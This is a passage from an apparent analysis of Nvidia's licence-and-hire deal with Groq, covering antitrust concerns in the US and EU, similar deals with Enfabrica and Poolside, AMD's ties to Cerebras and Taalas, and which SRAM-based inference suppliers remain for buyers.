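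The FTC's case against Meta shows the risk of waiting too long to challenge an acquisition. The agency sued years after Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp, and it lost because the judge found that the market had changed in the meantime. The market for fast inference is changing much faster than social media did. A court that reviews the Groq deal in 2028 might find five suppliers and conclude that the deal harmed nobody, but the number of suppliers wouldn't show what Groq could have become without it.

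European law has a similar difficulty. The Next Web argues that a licence followed by hiring doesn't clearly amount to a "concentration", the European Union's term for a merger. But the European Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was one, and Torys report that the Commission is encouraging member states to refer such deals to it.

### What became of Groq

HSF Kramer accept that a non-exclusive licence could be exclusive in practice, for instance if the startup shut down after granting it. Groq hasn't shut down, and The Next Web reports that it has been raising $650 million to rebuild around the remaining team.

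Groq is therefore better off than some other startups on the senators' list. Windsurf, a coding startup, lost its founders to Google in July 2025 and sold what was left to another company the same month. GroqCloud still competes with other services that run AI models, including Cerebras Cloud.

Groq seems to have stopped competing as a chip designer, though. It doesn't appear to have announced a new chip of its own since the deal, and it is installing Nvidia's racks instead. Groq hasn't published how many people left, so it may still employ some chip engineers, but if it were planning its own next generation of chips, it would probably have told investors and customers by now.

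The fundraising also suggests that Groq kept little of Nvidia's money. If it had kept even a tenth of the $17 billion, it would have had $1.7 billion and no obvious need to raise another $650 million. The deal rewarded Groq's owners but doesn't seem to have funded a new competitor to Nvidia's chips.

No other company appears to have licensed Groq's design in the year since the deal, which fits the senators' prediction that the licence would lose its value. This is fairly weak evidence, because negotiating such a licence could easily take a year, and a company might not announce one until it had a product.

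The senators seem to be right about chips, since Nvidia removed an independent chip designer from the market, but wrong about the cloud, because the service that most of Groq's users deal with continued. Nvidia also has a good reason to keep Groq healthy, because a collapse would make the non-exclusive licence look like a formality.

### Enfabrica and Poolside

Nvidia had used the same structure before. In September 2025 it spent more than $900 million to license the technology of Enfabrica, a startup whose chips connect large numbers of AI processors, and to hire its chief executive. The senators cited that deal in their letter to Huang. According to The Next Web, Nvidia has also paid $6 billion to license the "model factory" of Poolside, which builds AI coding models, and hired 109 of its staff.

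| Startup | Main business | Reported price | Did it compete with Nvidia's chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enfabrica | Networking chips | Over $900 million | Partly, in networking |
| Groq | Inference chips and cloud | $17 billion | Yes |
| Poolside | AI models for coding | $6 billion | No |

The Next Web says the pattern of deals may matter more to regulators than any single deal. The pattern is also reasonable evidence of intent. When Nvidia approached Groq, it knew from recent experience how quickly it could complete such a deal, so someone at the company very likely considered the effect on merger review.

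The pattern is much weaker evidence of harm to competition. Poolside didn't sell chips, and Nvidia presumably wanted better models or the people who build them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had also already used the same deal structure by the end of 2024, and a company might copy them because the method is fast and leaves unwanted liabilities with the startup.

A deal with another inference chipmaker would give more evidence of Nvidia's aims. The Next Web reports that Nvidia has been in talks with Rebellions, a Korean company in the same market as Groq. If Nvidia also licensed Rebellions' technology and hired its designers, it would be much harder to argue that the Groq deal was a one-off purchase of a product Nvidia lacked.

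### What partnering does

AMD's partnership left Cerebras as an independent chip designer with its own customers and shareholders. It also gave buyers a new, fast service that uses no Nvidia processors, though so far only for one model.

AMD's small investment in Cerebras falls more clearly under section 7 than Nvidia's $17 billion deal does, because the law covers buying "any part" of a company's shares. Shares bought solely as an investment are exempt, and AMD's stake is probably too small to concern a regulator anyway.

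AMD left Cerebras independent, but it is buying Taalas outright, which will remove a possible supplier from the market just as an acquisition by Nvidia would. AMD has a much smaller share of the GPU market than Nvidia, though, so a stronger AMD would probably give customers more choice. AMD also submitted the purchase to regulators. It announced the deal in August and expects it to close around the end of the year, which gives some idea of the delay Nvidia avoided.

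AMD's partnership with Cerebras is harder to judge. It gives buyers another option in the short run, and the extra customers could make Cerebras a stronger competitor to Nvidia's LPX.

Critics might say that the agreement will make Cerebras depend on the company it was supposed to challenge. In a January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, which the senators quoted, the FTC warned of "locking in the market dominance of large incumbent technology firms". The same could happen here if most of Cerebras's new customers came through Nvidia. Cerebras would then have reason to avoid anything that might upset Nvidia, such as cutting its prices to win customers from the LPX or putting much effort into its service with AMD. Nvidia could encourage this without any written restriction by giving Cerebras early or late access to new GPUs. Regulators in Europe and the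 United States had already looked into complaints that Nvidia favoured some customers when its chips were scarce.

There is no public evidence that any of this is happening, and the agreement is only a few days old. The best early sign will be whether Cerebras keeps adding models to the service that uses AMD's GPUs. If it moves that work to Nvidia's GPUs even though AMD's are cheaper or more efficient, the critics will have a stronger case.

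A partnership is easier to reverse than a licence-and-hire deal. If Cerebras left AMD, it would still have its engineers and its chip, and it could work with another GPU supplier. Groq could end its relationship with Nvidia too, but it would have to rebuild a design team before it could compete again.

### Which suppliers a buyer can choose from

In early December 2026, a company that wants SRAM-based decode has four main suppliers.

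| Supplier | Product | Buy or rent? | Main limitation | Does it need Nvidia hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Groq 3 LPX | Buy | No customer has clearly confirmed using it yet | Yes |
| Groq | GroqCloud | Rent | Older chips, with LPX racks still to come | Not for the older chips |
| Cerebras | CS-3 | Either | OpenAI has reserved much of its capacity | No, but it can use Nvidia's GPUs |
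| Amazon | Trainium3SR | Rent | Limited preview, one model | No |

Nebius also plans to rent out LPX capacity. Some smaller companies offer related designs. One is d-Matrix, a Californian startup that launched an SRAM-based accelerator card in 2024. Taalas isn't a substitute yet because its chips can run only small models.

A customer who wants fast answers through a cloud service has a reasonable choice of suppliers, and more than a year ago, mostly because of Amazon. A company that wants to run a very large model on machines in its own data centre has far fewer options. Before the Groq deal, it could choose between Groq and Cerebras, neither of which belonged to a GPU maker, but now the choice is between Nvidia and Cerebras. If it wants to avoid Nvidia, perhaps to keep bargaining power over GPU prices, Cerebras is the only established supplier left.
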